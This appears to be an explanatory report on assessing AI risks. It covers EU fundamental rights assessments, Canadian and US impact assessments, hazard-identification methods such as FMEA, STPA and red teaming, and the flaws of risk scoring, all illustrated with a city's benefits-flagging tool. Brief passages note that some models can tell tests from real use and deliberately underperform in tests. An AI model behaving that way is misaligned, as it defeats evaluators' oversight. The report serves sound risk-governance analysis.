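Many of these deployers must already carry out another assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to do a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The city would have to explain, among other things, why it needs applicants' earnings records and how it protects them.

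The two assessments overlap, but neither replaces the other. A data protection assessment can meet only part of Article 27, as the law firm activeMind.legal explains. For example, the city might show that it needs all the data it collects and still have no plan for an applicant who can't pay the rent while an official checks a flag.

The 2026 amendment lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, or copy them in, instead of writing them again. Some organisations will prefer to do both assessments in one document. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines them in 64 pages, with a separate test for whether each is necessary.

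Those tests can lead to different results. A private employer that sorts CVs with AI will often have to carry out a data protection assessment even though Article 27 does not apply to it. Data protection law, which already applies, therefore partly fills one of the largest gaps in Article 27.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

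| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk through the Annex III list, including the Article 27 duty | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk through product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, and a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged, so the city could wait until then if its tool stayed the same. A bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system has no deadline, which gives it a reason to avoid improving the system.

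According to the regulation, the delay is due to technical standards arriving late and national authorities being set up slowly. Under the law, a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

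When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that it would affect AI for analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards and other support were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Providers can now plan for a known date, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

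Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. By contrast, Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

The case for delay is stronger for providers than for deployers. A software company can reasonably ask which accuracy tests will satisfy the law before it redesigns a product. The city can work out who receives its benefits and how they can complain without a technical standard. But it would have had no official template on the original date, because even the draft came three months later.

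During the 16-month delay, the city's tool would produce about 1,600 wrong flags. If an assessment led the city to halve that number, about 800 people would avoid a three-week wait. The city could still do the assessment voluntarily, and would lose little by starting early.

### Canada, the United States and South Korea

In Canada's federal government, whether a system must be assessed depends on the type of decision it is used for. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the federal directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. A simple spreadsheet formula could therefore qualify, even if no one calls it AI.

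The department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score places the project at one of four levels. At level 2 and above, experts review the project, and the department must publish their review or a summary before the system goes into production. The experts check the questionnaire first, because a wrong answer could place the project at too low a level and exempt it from other requirements. The directive applies to federal departments, not to cities or private companies.

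In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, but an agency can argue that a particular system is not. For instance, if an official reviews every case that a system flags, the agency might argue that the flag is not a principal basis for the decision. That argument would be harder to make in Canada, where systems that only support a decision must also be assessed.

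Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As first written, it required deployers to assess AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and to repeat the assessment every year. Legislators later postponed its start to June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so the 2024 text shows how such a law can work but may not match what companies must do now.

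California has two sets of rules that can require a risk assessment. Under privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026, businesses must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including in automated technology for significant decisions about people. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that were already under way. A separate law covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties, including publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risks.

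South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It lists high-impact areas much as the EU does, but companies need only make an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Public bodies are supposed to favour products that have been assessed, which gives companies that want government customers a commercial reason to do an assessment. The Act also requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

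### What each trigger misses

A list of areas covers only the dangers that legislators thought of. Replika, the AI companion app that Italy blocked in 2023, does not fit naturally into any of the EU's eight areas. The Commission can add uses within those areas, but adding an area requires new legislation.

A trigger based on decisions can miss people about whom no decision is made. For example, if a city's public chatbot wrongly tells carers that they can't claim a benefit, some will not apply, so no official will make a decision about them.

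Rules based on the type of organisation are easy to apply, because a public body, for example, knows that it is one. But the harm a system does may depend little on who runs it. Under Article 27, a village that uses AI to screen 50 applicants for social housing must carry out an assessment, while a retailer that uses it to screen 50,000 job applicants does not have to.

Training compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to evaluate it and reduce those risks. But a developer could probably train the city's benefits tool on a laptop, and compute is almost no help in predicting the harm such a small model can do in a sensitive job.

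Compute may also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in December 2026 that most of its models from that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California and South Korea count operations the same way, those models fall below both thresholds. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them.

Any fixed threshold will have this problem while training methods improve. If developers could reach the same ability each year with a third of the previous year's compute, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold. After three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's. Legislators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

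A trigger based on capability avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, however cheaply the developer trained it. Several developers already use capability thresholds, the levels at which their own frameworks require stronger safeguards. But somebody has to test a model to know whether it has crossed a threshold, so a law would have to require testing some models that may turn out to be harmless. The EU uses compute as a first filter and lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. This can bring in a model that the filter missed, provided the Commission learns about its capabilities in time.

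## Listing the known and foreseeable risks

An assessor can't weigh a harm that nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list of risks weakens the whole assessment. To build the list, the assessor decides what counts as part of the system, identifies whom it may affect, and considers what could happen when people use it properly, make mistakes with it or abuse it. Several methods can help identify harms, but each tends to miss some that another would find.

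### Drawing the boundary

The boundary should include whatever the people doing the work can control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the example of a roofing company, which can put a fence round the roof it is repairing but not round the neighbour's. If the software company in the earlier example looks only at its model, it will find errors in the scores. The city can look at the whole process, including the application form, the officials' checks, the letters to applicants and the payments. The three-week delay is visible only in the whole process, because the tool itself never stops a payment.

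A general-purpose model has so many uses that a boundary around "use" is too vague to help. For an image generator, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one kind of output, video storyboards. They could then ask who writes the prompt, which filters apply and who decides to publish.

Companies also build products with one another's models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says there is no standard way to list everything a product depends on. A risk that arises from how two companies' products interact may therefore be missing from both companies' assessments.

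The next step is to list the people affected, who are often not the users. For self-driving cars, one engineering standard lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. The city's list would start with applicants and officials, and might add applicants' children and landlords, and the charities that help with appeals.

The assessor then follows an application through the process. Engineers sometimes do this by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step. In the city, "no letter" would mean that an applicant never learns why the money is late, and "more flags" would mean a queue that officials cannot clear. The assessor considers misuse separately, since a vindictive former partner might report a false change of address to get somebody flagged. Even normal use can do harm, for instance when a correct flag stops a family's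 money over an honest mistake on the form.

The results usually go into a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register also record the scope, assumptions, methods and any later changes, so that readers can see which areas were not examined.

### What counts as known or reasonably foreseeable

The AI Act's requirement to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks also covers harms that have not yet occurred. The software company could not omit the risk that its update would penalise clumsy English just because no applicant had complained.

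The requirement doesn't cover harms that a competent assessor would not have expected, but what an assessor should expect changes over time. In 2015, few would have foreseen that applicants would write their letters with chatbots and that a tool might flag those letters as suspicious. An assessor who overlooked this today would have little excuse. Almost any harm looks foreseeable after it has happened, so a dated register is also useful evidence of what the company had considered beforehand.

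*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes EU law as covering "known knowns". This reading of "reasonably foreseeable" is too narrow, but it may fairly describe what organisations do. The paper observes that most assessment frameworks rely on checklists or questionnaires about already known impacts.

### Risk catalogues

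The largest such checklist is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that its researchers extracted from existing lists. It began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents. Version 4 brought the number of documents to 74 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The March 2026 edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as 1,725 risks.

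The repository sorts risks by cause and by type of harm. The causal scheme classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment. The scheme for types of harm has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, divided into 24 subdomains. An assessor can go through all 24 in an afternoon. For the city, "unequal performance across groups" would prompt the assessor to compare applicants' error rates, and "overreliance and unsafe use" would prompt them to ask how officials respond to a flag.

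A shorter list can omit many risks. The average document in the repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and these risks matter more as companies let AI agents deal with one another. Documents also use the same word for different risks. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching people.

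Even the full repository is only a starting point. It does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. Its researchers left out lists that cover a single sector, so a hospital would benefit from consulting a medical list too. They also haven't tested whether different users would classify a new risk in the same way. General entries don't specify which groups the city should compare, so someone who knows about benefits has to suggest people with irregular earnings.

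Official lists are shorter because regulators write them for particular purposes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI services with 31 categories, covering matters such as content, discrimination and reliability. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer of such a model has to deal with these, but a company that builds a benefits tool on the model would need a different list.

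### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so. Well-known ones include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, which journalists maintain. An assessor can use them to see how a harm came about, which a catalogue entry seldom explains. Researchers also use them to write better catalogues. Two of the documents added to the MIT repository in December 2025 were based on incidents, one on 499 failures of generative AI and the other on 135 cases involving chatbots.

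Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or serious ones. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, while the city's 1,200 late payments might never get one because each applicant knows only about their own. Databases also can't include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

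Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, used past incidents to look for bad ideas before anyone builds them. They gathered 478 cases of harm and merged those with similar causes and outcomes, leaving 261. They then added 64 widely used AI applications and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774. They excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they wanted cases in which a system had done harm even when used as intended.

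The researchers rated each case by how much expertise the task requires and how well the AI has to perform to be useful. Five of them then labelled the likely causes of harm, such as poor data, and held weekly discussions for a year about how to group them. This produced seven matrices showing which combinations of factors are dangerous. A "mismatch" is a gap between the performance a task needs and what a model can realistically achieve. For example, transcribing voicemail needs only moderate accuracy because listeners can work out a garbled word, but a court transcript has to be nearly perfect.

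The city's tool is correct for 40% of the applications it flags. That may be good enough to choose which files an official reads first while payments continue, but it is a poor basis for stopping somebody's payments. The mismatch comes from how the city uses the flags, and the city could have noticed it before buying the tool.

Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on six case studies and got feedback from about 28 outside academics, data scientists and designers, but they call this assessment preliminary. The 774 cases also can't show how common each kind of failure is, because the researchers merged similar incidents and chose many of the other examples themselves.

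### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of the system being assessed, rather than from harm that occurred elsewhere, as databases do. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, including on military technology and the Apollo programme. The assessor lists each function of a system, or each step of a process, and asks how it could fail, why, what would happen, and how somebody would notice. The assessor also scores the possible failures so that the team can rank them.

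Part of an analysis of the city's tool might look like this:

| Function | Failure | Effect | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the address | Treats a recent move as suspicious | Payment arrives three weeks late | Records are out of date | An official checks the flag |
| Compare earnings over time | Treats irregular earnings as suspicious | Payment arrives three weeks late | Training data contained few such applicants | An official checks the flag |
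| Score the application | Misses an improper claim | City pays money it does not owe | Applicant has learned what the tool looks for | City audits a random sample |

FMEA is good at finding faults in individual parts, including some that sound trivial. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied it to a model that generates images from text. They examined six steps in preparing the training data and found 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The finished model would then serve artists from those groups badly.

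The city's table is weak in its last column, which relies on the official to catch the tool's mistakes but does not cover what happens if the official misses them.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. It builds on a theory of accidents that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In the city, an assessor would go through four steps:

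1. Name the losses to prevent. One is that an eligible applicant is refused a benefit.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back to them. The tool advises the official, the official decides on the payment, and a manager sets the official's targets. Complaints and appeals should tell the manager about mistakes.
3. Look for actions that could be unsafe if somebody takes them, fails to take them or takes them at the wrong time. The official might confirm a wrong flag.
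4. Explain how that could happen. The official may be short of time, may not see the reason for the flag, or may have to justify every disagreement with the tool.

Suppose staff cuts double each official's caseload. Confirming a flag takes one click, while overruling it takes a written explanation that a supervisor may question. Officials start to defer to the tool, and over a year they confirm 120 of the 1,200 wrong flags. Those 120 people lose the benefit instead of waiting three weeks for it. The city's records now show 920 real problems and 1,080 wrong flags, so the tool appears to have improved from 40% to 46% correct, although nobody has changed it.

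The earlier table omitted this harm because it listed the official's check only as a safeguard. A careful analyst could have listed the check as a separate step and asked how it might fail. STPA makes the omission less likely because its diagram includes the official as a controller, and the analyst must ask a question about every controller.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, found much the same danger when they applied STPA to a real tool. A Dutch city that they do not name uses software called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so caseworkers may assume that it simply follows the law. But it could still reach the wrong answer from an out-of-date record. The city's public register stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision.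 It does not show whether caseworkers have time to disagree, or that quality-assurance staff check whether departures from the software's recommendation are justified.

The researchers constructed this scenario and did not observe a caseworker wrongly deferring to Avola. But they found that the city would have trouble noticing if it happened. Its fundamental rights assessment stated that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff also handled complaints one at a time, a pattern might go unnoticed, and the developer would never hear that something needed correcting.

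Organisations sometimes tell their staff to defer to an AI system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature babies, in which a doctor makes the final decision. They point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use it, the system starts to control what they do, even if everybody still calls it decision support. They also added a type of scenario that older uses of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) seldom needed, in which an update or a new use changes what the AI can do and the existing safeguards no longer fit.

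The text-to-image study offers some direct evidence on how the two methods compare, because the researchers also used STPA on the preparation of the training data. They found 22 unsafe actions. Some matched the FMEA results, including the loss of new English words. Others concerned relations between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them. This supports the idea that STPA finds more organisational problems. But the study covered a single product, and the same lead author carried out both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so it can't show how different teams would fare with each method.

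STPA can also miss risks, because it covers only what somebody has put in the diagram. If the city forgot to include the charity that helps people appeal, the analysis would not cover what happens when the charity closes. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so it can produce a long list that does not distinguish plausible scenarios from far-fetched ones.

### Asking people

The assessor can fill some of those gaps by talking to people outside the project. De Troya and colleagues brought in eight participants: four from the city, two from the office of an ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. Six marked up a map of the system. City staff added the politicians who approve it. The civil society participants added other places to complain, such as the data protection authority, and asked whether anybody had repeated the risk assessments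 for the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them said their work was about the human interest, which called for "a completely different way of thinking". But they noticed that the map contained only one human connection, between the citizen and the caseworker.

None of the eight was a benefit applicant or a caseworker. The researchers chose organisations that already speak for citizens, partly because people who have been harmed may need legal or technical help to make their case. But an applicant could describe what three weeks without money is like, and a caseworker could say whether time pressure leads people to accept the software's answer. Consultation can also miss harms that people don't know they have suffered, for example when a job applicant never finds out that software rejected them.

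Barnett and colleagues asked members of the public about ten harms that generative AI might cause through the news media, such as misinformation, unemployment and addiction. Participants read short stories about these harms and suggested who should do what to prevent them, for example that schools should promote healthy habits in using generative AI. Each harm attracted about 48 suggestions. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that could not become policy, which left 228 suggestions, between 16 and 31 for each harm. A second group rated how far they agreed with each suggestion and how urgent it was, and a language model turned the results into one-page summaries for policymakers.

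The study shows that people without specialist training can produce many proposals and say who should be responsible. It is less helpful for discovering risks because the researchers had already chosen the harms. An assessor who wanted the public to find new risks would have to ask a more open question, such as what could go wrong if a city used this tool.

Language models can help prepare such exercises. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the stories, which are set in the United States five years in the future. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, people rated the harms for severity, plausibility and other qualities, both with and without a policy requiring transparency. Barnett and colleagues preferred GPT-4's stories because those written by people tended to mix several harms. That preference makes sense for a survey about one harm at a time, but a risk assessor may want the mixture,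 since a real applicant might fall behind on rent, fail to reach an official and then miss the deadline for an appeal.

In these experiments, GPT-4 illustrated harms from an existing list, so the results do not show whether a model can find harms that people have missed. Asking a model for ideas takes little effort, and even a few good suggestions could make it worthwhile. But a model is trained on what people have already written, which gives some reason to expect familiar answers. Someone who knows the system still has to decide which suggestions are plausible.

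### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. They might submit pairs of invented applications to the city's tool, identical except that one applicant in each pair has recently moved. They could also alter a fraudulent application until it gets through. Such tests can turn a suspected risk into a known one and give the software company an example it can use to reproduce and fix the problem.

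A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret than one that does. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may have fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results. Bengio and colleagues reported that some models can distinguish a test from real use. Testers may also look mainly for the kinds of failure they expect.

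Most adversarial tests examine the model, so they would not reveal that officials defer to it. To test for this, the city could mix invented honest applications, all flagged, into the officials' normal work and count how many of the flags they confirm. If they confirmed 10 out of 100, the city would have good reason to worry about the flags they had confirmed on real applications.

### Why familiar risks crowd out others

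An assessor can deal with a familiar risk quickly because it already has a name, examples and often a test, while an unfamiliar one takes time to describe and may turn out not to be a real risk. A company may also hesitate to write down an unfamiliar risk because somebody may later ask about it. If the law requires only known and reasonably foreseeable risks to be listed, a busy assessor can stop after completing the usual list.

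Risk catalogues reinforce one another because researchers compile them from earlier catalogues as well as reported incidents, and companies use them to decide what to test. A risk can appear in dozens of documents because their authors read the same papers, so the number of mentions is weak evidence of how likely it is. Readers may also assume that a long catalogue is complete when it isn't.

Practical considerations narrow the list further. To choose their ten harms, Barnett and colleagues first ranked a longer list by severity, plausibility and similar measures. An expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten, including changes to people's jobs, with harms that policy seemed more likely to reduce. That was reasonable for a study meant to advise policymakers, but if every assessor did the same, harms without an obvious remedy would repeatedly be left out.

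Ziosi and colleagues see a similar pattern among frontier developers. Their safety frameworks concentrate on what a model is able to do, such as help with biological weapons, and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. They pay less systematic attention to the tools a model can use, the people who have access to it and the products it becomes part of. How to include these is one of five problems with identifying risks that the paper treats as unresolved. The other four are:

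- how to account for complex interactions and unknown risks, which existing techniques capture poorly
- how to foresee events that have no precedent, when incident databases are unrepresentative
- how to describe the effectiveness of safeguards that have hardly any record in real use
- how to anticipate consequences early, when many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their products

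On most of these, Ziosi and colleagues think frontier AI does not fit established risk management well. But they see the neglect of tools, access and products as a failure to apply what people already know, so developers could start to correct it now. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions to any of the five.

These problems are less severe for a system with a narrow purpose. The city knows what its tool is for, who uses it and whom it affects, and it can question both groups. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that someone will build it into a benefits tool.

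## Scoring likelihood and severity

Once an assessor has listed the risks, someone has to decide which ones to deal with first. The city might have 40 entries in its risk register and enough staff to work on five. To choose them, it could score the system with a questionnaire that adds up points, place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity, or estimate the harm in figures such as dollars lost or people hurt per year.

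### Canada's points total

Canada's federal departments use a points total to decide how strictly to control an automated decision system. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, 65 questions about risk can add up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
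| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The score, as a percentage of 169, places the project at one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) is above 75%. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before development, test and monitor the results, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including those for peer review and human involvement in decisions, increase with the level.

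Another 41 questions cover mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risks. They are worth up to 77 points. The department can deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, or 62.

Suppose a federal department plans a benefits tool like the city's and scores 98 risk points, or 58%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the project stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which is Level II. Mitigation points beyond 62 don't lower the score further.

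The deduction changes the level only for projects fairly close to a boundary. Risk scores between 51% and about 58% fall from Level III to Level II, and those between 76% and about 88% fall from Level IV to Level III. A project scoring 65% would fall to about 55% and keep the same duties.

### Should promised safeguards lower the duties?

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives two wordings of most mitigation questions, one for each stage. For example, the department answers at the design stage whether there will be a process for people to challenge decisions, and before production whether there is one. The first score can therefore include credit for safeguards that are only planned.

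There is a reasonable case for this. A system with a good appeals process does less harm than the same system without one, and the prospect of lighter duties encourages departments to plan one early. The second questionnaire should catch promises that a department has not kept.

But the duties that become lighter include peer review and human involvement, which can show whether the other safeguards work. The answers also indicate mainly whether a safeguard exists, not how good it is. An appeals process that takes three months gets the same "yes" as one that takes three days. A department can get the deduction without consulting anyone, because the consultation questions are worth only 10 of the 77 points and the other 67 exceed the threshold.

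The deduction also applies to the whole score, regardless of which risks the safeguards reduce. Many of the mitigation questions are about privacy, record keeping and data quality. Good answers to these could move the benefits tool to Level II even if applicants still waited three weeks for their money. It would be safer to give credit only for safeguards already in place, and to base the level of peer review on the score before the deduction.

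The scoring also handles missing information poorly. Under the official instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but incautious for risk questions, because a department that has not investigated a danger may score lower than one that has investigated and found it. Some questions reduce the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer.

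### How a total can hide a grave harm

Canada adds the scores from all areas together, so low scores in one area can offset high scores in another. Data questions carry slightly more points than questions about the impact on people. Even the most serious answers about harm can't take a project to Level III by themselves. A project that scored the full 52 points for impact, the full 8 for the type of decision and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 35.5%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Such a project is unlikely, since a system with severe effects would normally pick up points in other areas too.

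*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) criticises both the single total and Canada's 80% and 15% thresholds. The alternative is to rate the risk to each fundamental right separately, without combining the ratings. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) explains this method to researchers who want EU funding for projects that use AI. The European Commission's research department published the note in May, but it is not official EU guidance.

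For each right, the assessor gives a rating of low, medium, high or very high. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, this depends on the probability of harm, the number of people exposed, the gravity of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. DPD en xarxa's template, which uses the same ingredients, shows the order in which to combine them:

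1. Rate the probability of harm and the share of people exposed, then combine them into a likelihood.
2. Rate the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it, then combine them into a severity.
3. Combine likelihood and severity into an overall rating for that right.

Each combination uses a grid, in which the assessor finds the row for one rating and the column for the other.

The city would need to give particular attention to the right not to suffer discrimination. Wrong flags happen every week, so their probability is very high. They affect 720 of the 4,000 applicants with irregular earnings, so the city might rate exposure as medium and likelihood as high. A late payment can lead to a tenant losing their home, a grave harm that is hard to reverse, so severity might also be high. The overall rating would then be high.

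Suppose the city rates the risk of discrimination as high and the risks to data protection and freedom of expression as low. If it counted low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the average would be 1.7, which rounds to medium. If it then assessed seven more rights and rated the risks to them as low, the average would fall to 1.2, and the system would appear low-risk only because the assessment was more thorough. If the city keeps the ratings separate, the risk of discrimination remains high however many other rights it considers.

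Safeguards also have to reduce the particular risk they are meant for. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software based on a method that Mantelero helped develop. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) explains that users rate each affected right, enter their safeguards and then calculate the residual risk. If the city encrypted applicants' files, it could lower its rating for data protection, but the rating for discrimination would not change. In Canada, by contrast, privacy measures can contribute to a deduction from the whole score.

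The Catalan authority tried the method on four real cases before presenting it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Mantelero's university said these cases showed how to simplify an assessment by avoiding long checklists. The authority also warned users that the software's results depend on what they enter. Two assessors could disagree about whether 720 people out of 4,000 is a medium or high exposure, and they can't use the software to resolve that disagreement.

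Some offsetting can still happen within a single right. If a harm is devastating but affects very few people, the low exposure reduces the likelihood, which may reduce the overall rating. Exposure also depends on which group the assessor chooses, since the same 720 people are 18% of applicants with irregular earnings but less than 4% of all applicants.

Separate ratings also leave officials with a difficult choice when, for example, one tool poses a high risk of discrimination and another poses medium risks to both privacy and access to benefits. Averaging the ratings would produce an answer, but only by assuming that every right matters equally and that one high risk equals some number of low ones. Officials who see the separate ratings at least have to defend their choice.

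### Where grids go wrong

Companies use similar grids for risks of every kind. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a typical version, in which the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A likelihood score of 1 might mean a chance below 1%, and a score of 5 a chance above 90%. A severity score of 1 might mean a mild inconvenience to a user, and a score of 5 a death or more than $10 million of damage.

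A grid treats everything inside a category as equal, so a small difference across a boundary can matter more than a huge difference within a category. Suppose a company calls a risk "likely" if its chance is above 20% and "serious" if it would harm at least 100 people:

| Risk | Chance | People harmed if it happens | Position on the grid | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 100 | Likely and serious | 21 |
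| B | 19% | 10,000 | Unlikely and serious | 1,900 |

The company would deal with risk A first, although the expected harm from risk B is about 90 times greater. Extra categories would help here, but the top category normally has no upper limit, so one death and a thousand deaths both score 5 for severity on the scale from 1 to 5.

Multiplying the scores introduces another error, because they are only ranks. A 95% chance of a mild inconvenience (5 × 1) and a 0.9% chance of $10 million in damage (1 × 5) both score 5. If the inconvenience costs the user $10, the expected losses are $9.50 and $90,000.

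The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the risks, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out. Wrong flags affect 6% of the city's applicants. If the city counted anything above 5% as likely, "wrong flags" would be a likely risk. But if it listed four causes separately, each affecting 1.5% of applicants, none would count as likely. An assessor could unintentionally underrate a serious problem by splitting it up this way.

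Researchers disagree about whether to score risks on a grid of likelihood and severity. *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, which is about companies trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities, strongly recommends these grids. They are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic AI risks with its other risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) finds flaws at every stage of using them and recommends quantitative methods wherever possible, though it accepts that these can also leave out important inputs.

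A company can keep using grids and still avoid the worst mistakes if the assessor writes the estimated chance and number of people affected next to each category. With those estimates in the table above, anyone can see that risk B deserves attention first. A grid is more dangerous when the assessor records only the categories.

### Multiplying the steps to harm

The simplest quantitative estimate is the number of people exposed multiplied by the probability of each step that leads to the harm. The city has 20,000 applicants a year, and the tool wrongly flags 6% of them. If 25% of those people miss a rent payment because of the delay, the estimate is 20,000 × 0.06 × 0.25, or 300 people a year.

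The city has counted the applicants and the wrong flags, but it might know very little about how many delayed applicants miss rent. If it knows only that the share is between 10% and 40%, the answer could be anywhere from 120 to 480 people. The estimate is as uncertain as that one input, so a survey of 200 delayed applicants would improve it more than another audit of the software.

For frontier models, assessors have to estimate most of the steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three things: how often somebody starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to the end, and the harm if it does. They also quote a simpler formula from Wisakanto and colleagues for the probability of a harmful scenario:

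*P*(capability exists) × *P*(someone misuses it, if it exists) × *P*(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

If these probabilities were 90%, 10% and 2%, the probability of harm would be 0.18%. Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. An assessor who forgot this might double-count the chance that the capability does not exist, which would make the answer far too low.

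In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the method has four factors, because the number of attackers and the number of attempts by each one are separate. An invented example shows how modest changes combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks per group each year | 5 | 6 |
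| Chance that an attack succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Damage from each success | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $10 million | $32.4 million |

The expected damage more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than 50%. A company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

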